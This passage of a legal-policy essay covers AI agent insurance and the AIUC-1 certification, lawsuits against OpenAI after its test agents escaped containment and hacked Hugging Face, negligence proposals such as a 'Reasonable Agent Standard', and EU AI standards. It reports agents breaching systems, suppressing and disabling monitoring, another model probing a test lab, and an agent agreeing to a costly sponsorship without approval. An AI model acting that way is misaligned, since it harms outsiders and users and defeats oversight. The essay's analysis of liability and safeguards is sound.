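Advocates of agent insurance hope to repeat what property insurers did for electrical equipment. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to deal with the new fire risks from electricity. UL wrote standards, tested products and certified those that passed. No law required manufacturers to use UL, but insurers and retailers came to look for its mark. Electrical codes later began to require certification by an approved body, such as UL, for some products. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers had also formed, drafted the US code.

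Trout and colleagues give the example of a circuit breaker that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL studied the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in 1996. The US electrical code required such breakers from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Wiring, appliances and houses also changed in those years, so the figures do not show how much of the fall was due to the breakers.

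This history shows that insurers can turn a private standard into something close to law, but electrical equipment is much easier to certify than an agent. Circuit breakers of a given model are nearly identical and work the same way after installation. An agent can change overnight when its developer updates the underlying model or its owner connects a new tool. The study acknowledges that standards for agents would need to be revised much faster than UL's.

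### Why agents are hard to insure

Most insurers already cover some losses from AI agents unintentionally. A professional liability policy that never mentions AI may still pay when a firm's agent gives a client bad advice. The study estimates that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in such "silent" cover, for which they charged no premium. This estimate can only be rough, because the study also reports that many insurers do not ask their customers about AI and have no data.

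The risk is also concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of business use of the large models on which agents run, so a fault in one company's model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million in a year. If a single fault in a shared model causes all of them, it will usually pay nothing, but about once a century it will owe $1 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer must hold far more capital, which raises premiums.

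Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but Trout and colleagues also argue that loss data age too fast for this. According to the study, the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. That is six doublings in two years, so a two-year-old claim may reveal little about an agent on sale today.

The study's answer is to price an agent partly from tests. In simplified form,

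premium = (number of actions × chance of failure × average loss) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments a year, one in 50,000 goes to the wrong account, and each mistake costs $40,000. The expected loss is $80,000 a year, and if the insurer's margin is 20% of the premium, the premium is $100,000. A safeguard that halved the error rate would save the customer $50,000 a year in premiums, whether or not it appeared on any checklist.

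However, tests are a poor guide to rare failures. If the agent made 1,000 test payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000, which is 150 times the rate assumed above. The insurer would need about 150,000 payments without a mistake to be reasonably sure the rate was no higher than one in 50,000. An automated test could include that many payments, but the result would be useful only if the invoices resembled those the agent would handle at work.

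### Standards as underwriting tools and as protection from legal risk

A shared standard would lower insurers' costs. An underwriter, who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price, could rely on an audit report instead of writing a new questionnaire for each applicant. The logs and test results that the standard required would also help the insurer work out what went wrong after an accident and whether the policy covers it.

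The study's second argument is that a widely used standard would make court rulings on the duty of care more predictable, because judges and juries would have a common account of reasonable precautions. This matters to insurers because one ruling can change what the law demands of every company they cover. Legislatures could go further and make certification a defence, as Ohio did for security frameworks. Trout and colleagues accept that, without such a law, a certificate will almost never decide a negligence case by itself. They also expect US courts to give more attention to NIST's free AI Risk Management Framework than to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that companies have to buy.

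The blood bank cases support this caution, since even the courts that deferred to a profession's practice looked at the evidence behind it. Insurers may affect the standard of care more by shaping custom. If most insurers require a control, most insured companies will adopt it, and plaintiffs can then cite it as common practice, even against a company without insurance.

But insurers do not always gain from stricter standards. A liability insurer pays when its customer is at fault, so it benefits if courts accept an easy standard as sufficient. The study argues that insurers will balance everyone's interests because they pay for the harm, but concedes in a footnote that this depends on how well liability law works. In a state like Georgia, a careless company may owe nothing to the people whose data it leaks, so its liability insurer has little to lose from the carelessness.

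### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC published its standard for agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard has more than 50 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The controls map to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, among other sources. Auditors may therefore come to use OWASP's agent list through another organization's standard, as they did with its web list.

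For false statements by an agent, AIUC-1 calls for measures such as filters that check answers against source material and citations the user can see. The agent must also reach a set score in tests. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the usual process, which takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the company fill the gaps.
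3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks, false answers and unsafe use of tools.
4. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms.

Sigman works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of operational controls, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation. AIUC repeats the technical tests and updates the standard every quarter, and the full audit is annual. Quarterly tests are an improvement on annual card assessments like Target's, but a changed agent could still run untested for up to three months.

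ISO/IEC 42001 certifies something different, the system of policies and responsibilities through which an organisation manages its AI.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | A particular agent and the controls around it | An organisation's AI management system |
| Who approves the auditors | AIUC | Independent accreditation bodies |
| Performance tests | The agent must reach set scores | The organisation must test, but the standard sets no scores |
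| False answers by an agent | Specific safeguards | No mention; a general duty to verify and validate systems |
| Revision | Every quarter | Probably about every five years |

Much of this comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who have a stake in AIUC-1, but it matches the accounts of Zeltser and Sigman. A company with the ISO certificate could still release an agent that fails badly, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers only the agent that AIUC tested. Zeltser advises buyers to check for both certificates.

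### Who holds a certificate and what cover follows

Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced in May that its agents had passed an AIUC-1 audit by Schellman. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, says it was the first to have an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 for its voice agents. Both announcements are advertising, and neither includes the number of companies that have sought a certificate because a customer or insurer demanded one.

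Established institutions have begun to support the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lets certified companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of security information. In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC to offer a certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' report on a supplier's general controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Large customers already ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports. If they start asking for the combined version, AIUC-1 could become a normal contract term without help from insurers.

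### One company writes, tests, certifies and insures

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. The customer also chooses its auditor. It decides which system to submit, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". In some areas, such as safety and effects on society, the customer can satisfy a control with documents alone.

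AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, since it loses money when a certified agent causes harm. This is an advantage over the card industry's arrangement, in which the assessor did not insure the merchants it passed. But the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears, and the incentive does not apply when a certified company buys its insurance elsewhere or has none. UL also began as an insurers' project, but its founders had fire losses to reduce before they had certificates to sell, whereas AIUC is a start-up that needs customers for both its insurance and its certificates.

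### AI exclusions in general policies

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. These are the basic policies that cover businesses against claims for injury, property damage and some advertising offences. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80% of such exclusion forms, according to Trout and colleagues.

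*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. No product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer replaced the lost cover. Specialist cover is available, however. *Armilla AI*, a profile published by Lloyd's, describes a firm that sells only AI liability insurance, on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. The study found separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, far below what the largest companies would need.

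The standard clause defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including computer code. This covers both a tool that drafts advertisements and an agent that acts on its own, though their risks are very different. It may also be hard to decide whether AI caused a loss. For example, an insurer and a policyholder could reasonably disagree if an employee relies on an AI summary and then gives a customer dangerous instructions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons also expects disputes over cover (2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

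An exclusion in a general liability policy would have little effect on the company whose agent pays clients' bills, because a mistaken payment injures nobody and damages no property. Exclusions in the company's cyber or professional policies would matter much more.

A blanket exclusion for AI gives a company no reason to follow any framework, because careful and careless companies both lose their cover. But a company that needs to replace that cover may find few insurers still selling it, and those insurers can insist on a certificate.

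### Whether insurers reward safety or paperwork

Cyber insurance provides the closest evidence. Insurers clearly changed companies' security measures on paper, and probably in practice. By 2022 most insurers required multi-factor authentication, although no general law did. Trout and colleagues think that competition for customers weakened insurers' demands before ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, and that earlier pressure from insurers might have reduced the damage.

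It is harder to show that these demands prevented losses. The study compares insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. The gap between the best and worst quartiles of large cyber insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which the study attributes partly to better selection of customers and stricter security requirements. But the study grouped insurers by their loss ratios, so luck alone would produce some gap, and a surge in large claims would widen it. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio without making anyone safer, by charging more or refusing more claims.

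A survey of German businesses is more useful because it measures actual losses. Over four years, cyber losses grew by about 70% among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. Insurance may have slowed the growth, though businesses that buy it may have been more careful to begin with. But according to the study, scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurance improves security, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurers can pay a ransom.

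Insurers also have less incentive to reward precautions because insurance covers only 28% of the loss in the average breach at an insured business. If a precaution prevents $100,000 of losses, the insurer saves about $28,000 and has no financial reason to offer a premium discount larger than that.

Medicine offers a better precedent because insurers rewarded measures based on evidence about actual injuries. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US anaesthetists and their insurers studied claims together to find out what was killing patients. Insurers then cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and training probably account for some of that decline.

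Insurers have much less evidence of that kind about agents, and existing cyber checklists may not help much. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, found that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She has a commercial interest in that figure, but the general point is plausible, since multi-factor authentication does not stop an authorised agent from making a bad decision. An insurer that gave discounts on agent cover for such controls would mostly be rewarding paperwork. Discounts based on AIUC-1's performance tests would come closer to rewarding safety if agents with better scores cause fewer losses, but insurers will need several years of claims to check that.

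Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses from faults in the underlying models, because one fault could affect so many customers. To apply that exclusion, an insurer needs logs detailed enough to trace an error to the model, so it has a reason to require logging even where logging prevents no accidents. The insurer also saves nothing when a customer guards against model faults, because the policy excludes those losses. For example, a company that has a second developer's model check every large payment might get no discount for it, even if the check saves the company's clients far more than it costs.

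## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Unlike insurers and auditors, who set their terms in advance, courts usually judge conduct after something goes wrong. Two suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may be the first over harm that AI agents caused without instructions. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents left a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

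OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach. The data known to have leaked by then was fairly harmless, mainly the answers to a test of hacking ability. A claim for compensation might therefore have been small, and both suits focus on changing how OpenAI behaves.

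### The nonprofit's suit and the autonomy defence

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under this law, a plaintiff can sue over a violation of another law as an unlawful practice. LASST relies on the state's computer crime statute, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing such access. The owner of the computers could sue directly under that statute, but Hugging Face is not a party to the case.

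Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property of its own. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of working on other projects. This is a weak basis for a lawsuit, but it may be enough. In 2023 California's highest court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy, though time spent preparing the lawsuit would not have counted.

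OpenAI might argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. To block that argument, LASST cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed as AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the section. If a defendant "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, "it shall not be a defense" that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

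The section removes one defense but does not make a developer liable for everything its AI does. A defendant may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim. Knowledge is probably the hardest element for LASST to prove, because the computer crime statute covers only people who act knowingly. The law can attribute employees' knowledge to their company, but Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI system cannot be a legal agent, because agency requires consent and a shared understanding between two legal persons. On that view, information held by the agents would not count as OpenAI's knowledge.

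LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's own employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. According to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A court could accept both accounts and conclude that the company knew its test environment was insecure but did not know its agents would attack an outsider. That would look more like carelessness than knowledge, and this suit does not allege negligence.

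Section 1714.46 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff". Hugging Face suffered the break-in, whereas LASST lost staff time afterwards. OpenAI could argue that the section does not help a plaintiff so far removed from the hack.

### The Attorney General's suit

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. The traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that these people should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from it.

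Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, partly because the manufacturer no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. That objection is weaker here because OpenAI ran the tests itself, which makes it more like a factory leaking waste into a river than a company selling a product.

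California courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, much as Learned Hand weighed risk against the burden of a precaution. Krook notes that AI developers may argue that agents are useful enough to outweigh even large risks. Since the state is not asking the court to ban agents, it is fairer to compare the extra risk from testing without adequate safeguards with what OpenAI saved by omitting them.

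| | LASST | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Legal basis | Unfair competition, relying on the computer crime statute | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Main measure of conduct | Whether OpenAI knowingly caused unauthorised access | Whether the attack was foreseeable, and whether OpenAI kept to its own policies and assurances |
| Remedies sought | Injunctions and legal fees, but no damages | An end to the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits |

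OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the Attorney General's suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions.

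As of 5 December 2026, the state's suit was less than three weeks old and LASST's was less than ten weeks old, and no court appears to have ruled on either theory. OpenAI also faces other proceedings. MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported a subpoena from Alabama in August, and Florida asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, nonprofit groups have also sued Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others, alleging that they knowingly built technology that poses catastrophic risks.

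### Foreseeability and broken promises

The Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The strength of this allegation depends on how precisely a developer has to foresee the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers to argue that a harm was unforeseeable if it happened in a novel or complex way. Probably nobody at OpenAI predicted the exact sequence of events in July. But according to the complaint, the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which suggests that it foresaw the general danger.

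The courts in the UPMC and Wyndham cases did not require a company to predict how a particular hacker would get in. If judges take the same approach to agents, the novelty of an agent's route should not be much of an excuse. OpenAI's answer that every major lab faces the same challenge also makes it harder to call the danger unforeseeable. It may still help OpenAI show that its precautions matched industry custom, though after the tug case that would not be conclusive.

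The state also relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The complaint alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The FTC used the same approach against Guess. A court can compare a company's promises with what happened without first deciding what reasonable care requires, but a company that promises less is less exposed to such claims.

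Outside security frameworks have played little part in either case so far. LASST's main claim depends on knowledge and permission, so whether OpenAI followed published security lists would not decide it. A framework might help show wilful blindness if someone at OpenAI had read a specific warning and deliberately avoided checking whether it applied. The introduction to the state's complaint relies on foreseeability, internal policies and public assurances, and cites no outside framework. Frameworks would matter much more directly in a negligence claim by Hugging Face, because a jury would have to decide what a careful developer does.

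### What the October practices could add

The federal government published its ten practices for handling agent incidents in October 2026, too late to show what OpenAI should have known in July. They are also a poor measure of what was reasonable then, because the agencies wrote them with hindsight about that summer's incidents.

They could still help a plaintiff indirectly. If a practice matches an older outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an expert witness could cite that outcome to show that the precaution was familiar before July.

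The practices are much stronger evidence when judging later conduct. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about official advice that followed its own incident. Krook suggests that a future NIST standard for agents could also help developers, because following accepted practice would support a defence if it withstands "logical scrutiny". The October practices have not yet become accepted practice, but a developer that adopts them early will have some evidence of care.

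The voluntary frameworks may matter most if either plaintiff wins, because the court will then have to write an order. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. This states the required result but not which safeguards OpenAI needs. An order to test agents "reasonably" would resemble the one the Eleventh Circuit threw out in LabMD's case for being too vague to enforce. That decision does not bind a California state court, but the court would face the same difficulty.

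A judge could avoid this problem by borrowing specific practices, such as requiring OpenAI to preserve evidence after an incident and to confirm that containment works before restarting its agents. The FTC's settlement with Wyndham similarly required audits under the payment card standard. The judge's order would bind only OpenAI, although other developers' lawyers would certainly read it.

### How SB 53 makes a developer's own framework binding

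Another California law, SB 53, turns a framework written by the developer into a legal duty. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest AI models. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes it as imposing duties through safety frameworks, incident reports and risk management. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for breaking the framework, up to $1 million per violation.

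The developer must explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The October practices could therefore become binding on a company that writes them into its framework. But the law does not require any particular standard, so a cautious legal department might commit the company to as little as possible. The company must publish its framework, which offers some protection against this because customers, journalists and competitors can see if it is weak.

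SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The known harm to Hugging Face was far below those thresholds. But a developer that fails to follow its framework violates the law even if no catastrophe results. The state would have to show that OpenAI's published framework contained a commitment about testing or containment, and that OpenAI broke it.

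The allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies would fit SB 53 well if those policies were part of the published framework. The caption of the state's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. This does not rule out SB 53, because violating it might also count as an unlawful business practice. LASST bases its claim on the computer crime statute instead. If a private group tried to rely on SB 53 in the same way, the defendant could object that the legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General.

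### The FTC's investigation

The FTC has also confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

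A deception case would be easier for the FTC to bring than an unfairness case, because the agency could compare what the companies told customers about safety with what happened. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have exposed little that belonged to consumers, so to show unfairness the agency would probably need to argue that similar incidents are likely to cause consumers substantial injury.

### Whether negligence law suits agents

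Some lawyers doubt that a clearer definition of reasonable care would solve the problem. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne of the law firm Carter Ledyard questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. A developer that takes reasonable care is not liable for negligence, so the outsiders would bear the remaining risk.

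Suppose a developer has taken every precaution worth its cost, and each round of tests still has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 million of damage to other companies. The expected damage is $50,000 per round. If a round is worth only $30,000 to the developer, running it produces an expected net loss of $20,000 across all the companies. Negligence law gives the developer no reason to stop. Strict liability does, because however careful the developer had been, it would expect to pay $50,000 in damages for a round worth $30,000. If the round were worth $200,000, the developer would still run it and compensate anyone it harmed.

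Porcaro proposes strict liability of this kind, arguing that courts should treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, like blasting with explosives. Following a framework would then be no defence. Developers would adopt precautions only if they prevented losses, whether or not a framework listed them. But American courts usually reserve this rule for uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Hacking a company to obtain test answers injures nobody physically, so judges would have to extend the doctrine considerably.

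Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, would keep negligence but change it in two ways. Courts would recognise a duty of care for economic and emotional harm when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. If the model's behaviour resembled a crime or an intentional tort, the plaintiff could also reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Breaking into another company's computers seems to meet both conditions. Hugging Face would not have to identify the missing safeguard, and OpenAI could cite its compliance with a framework to argue to the jury that it had been careful.

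Another approach is to judge the agent's own performance. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to compare an AI system with both humans and other algorithms. A human security tester who broke into an uninvolved company would plainly have acted unreasonably. Other AI systems set a more lenient standard, since Porcaro notes that a different model tried to breach the test infrastructure of Britain's AI Security Institute. If this second comparison carried too much weight, a fault common to all AI systems could become acceptable.

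*Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a higher standard for agents built for a particular field, much as the law expects more of a specialist than of a generalist. The paper also notes that large developers might respond by selling general-purpose agents for the same work instead, which would lower their legal risk without making anyone safer.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

The most detailed proposal comes from Yao, whose "Reasonable Agent Standard" would have courts examine specific design features instead of the quality of an agent's output. It asks for four commitments:

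- **Confirmation before high-risk actions.** The agent describes what it plans to do and waits for approval if the action is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
- **Openness about uncertainty.** When a person may rely on its advice, the agent shows its sources and how confident it is.
- **Checks during the task.** The system regularly verifies that the agent is still pursuing the user's goals, especially when the work enters a sensitive area.
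- **Reliable records.** The developer or the company using the agent keeps logs of instructions, actions and approvals in a form that reveals tampering.

Yao illustrates the first commitment with an incident reported by the New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. A simple confirmation step would have shown him the sponsorship before the agent agreed to it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask permission for some technical operations, but Yao argues that they should also ask before actions with serious legal or financial consequences.

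Yao considers the standard practical to audit because an expert can inspect the software for these features. This is an advantage over an instruction to use "good engineering practices". But because the audit checks only whether the features exist, a developer could easily pass it with a confirmation step that does very little. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approving everything, that warnings may overload them, and that nobody has yet tested whether the standard improves their decisions.

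The requirement to keep records addresses the problem that a developer usually controls the best evidence of what its agents did. The Attorney General's suit illustrates this problem. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. Under Yao's proposal, a court could treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, or require the developer to prove its case without them.

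Yao designed the standard mainly for disputes in which a user and a developer can each blame the other. Mukherjee and Chang describe the same problem, in which the user argues that the instructions were lawful and the developer argues that the tool was general-purpose. In the Hugging Face case there was no separate user, because OpenAI built the agents, gave them their tasks and ran the tests. That makes it easier to decide who was responsible than it will be in most later cases.

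The incident also shows a limit of the standard, because confirmation steps, monitoring and logs work only if the agent cannot get around them. According to Boone, the Attorney General notes in the complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who found all four features in the software would still need to test whether a capable agent could switch them off.

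## European product liability and technical standards

In the United States, courts, legislatures and regulators have given voluntary frameworks legal force case by case, often years after they were written. European Union (EU) product law gives voluntary standards a legal role from the start. Legislation sets broad "essential requirements", such as adequate cybersecurity, and private bodies write standards containing the technical detail. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but if a product complies with one that the EU has officially listed, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

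The case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* dates this method, known as the New Approach, to 1985. It has four steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards bodies for a standard. These are usually CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC.
2. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, draft it.
3. The Commission reviews the result. For AI standards, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a substantive check against the legislation.
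4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

European standards drafters cannot change legal duties on their own, whereas in Nevada the payment card industry can change merchants' duties by revising its own standard. In Europe, a revised standard carries a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed it.

### James Elliott and the cracked youth centre

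James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the rock contained pyrite and that samples failed the Irish version of a European standard, particularly on sulphur. It held that Irish Asphalt had broken its contractual duty to supply rock of merchantable quality. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what legal status the standard had.

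In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a listed harmonised standard "forms part of EU law", because it determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had no legal effect until the Commission published its reference. The Court could therefore interpret it, as it interprets legislation. In *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, Cuccuru expects the ruling to involve European courts more in technical standardisation. In 2024 the Court relied on the ruling when it held that the Commission could not refuse a request for copies of four harmonised standards.

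The rest of the ruling limits the legal effect of a listed standard. The presumption exists so that products can circulate freely within the EU. It does not oblige a national court to presume that a seller has met its contract, and the buyer may prove a fault with tests other than those in the standard. A company that follows a listed standard can therefore still lose a lawsuit. The Court considered only a contract dispute over building materials, but its reasoning probably extends to other private claims unless legislation provides otherwise.

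### The AI Act and its late standards

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses the same method for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Article 40 provides the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes this presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which also include requirements on topics such as risk management, logging and human oversight.

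Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In the American cases a framework came first and gained legal force later, whereas EU legislators passed a binding law and then had to delay it, partly because private committees had not finished the standards.

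| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: main security requirements | 11 December 2027 |
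| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

To catch up, the standards bodies shortened their procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they may skip the final formal vote on an AI standard if the earlier consultation, called the enquiry, has a positive result. The drafters then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, but it means a company could gain the presumption by following a standard with gaps that reviewers had already pointed out.

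In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, which covers quality management. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the standard has applied since 14 October, after the Commission listed it. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17, which governs how a provider organises its work. Following the standard therefore does not show that a system can resist an attack.

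The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* records that the enquiry began on 7 May 2026 and that the standard was not yet harmonised, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

### Whether any of the standards addresses agents

None of the main AI Act standards is specifically about agents. An overview from the Council of the European Union lists five foundational standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The German standards body DIN describes the scope of the draft cybersecurity standard in terms close to Article 15 of the Act. The scope includes attacks on confidentiality, model flaws and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection could count as one of these inputs. An agent that misused its permissions without any attacker would be harder to cover with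 a standard organised around attacks.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain, and found no existing standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems, but it does not specify that the logs must record an agent's tool use, changes to its memory or the tasks it delegates. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, but an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory may escape notice for longer.

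Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk rules. The stand-alone category covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that pays invoices or tidies a family's files normally would not, so Article 15 and its future standard would not apply to the latter.

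### The code of practice and the Cyber Resilience Act

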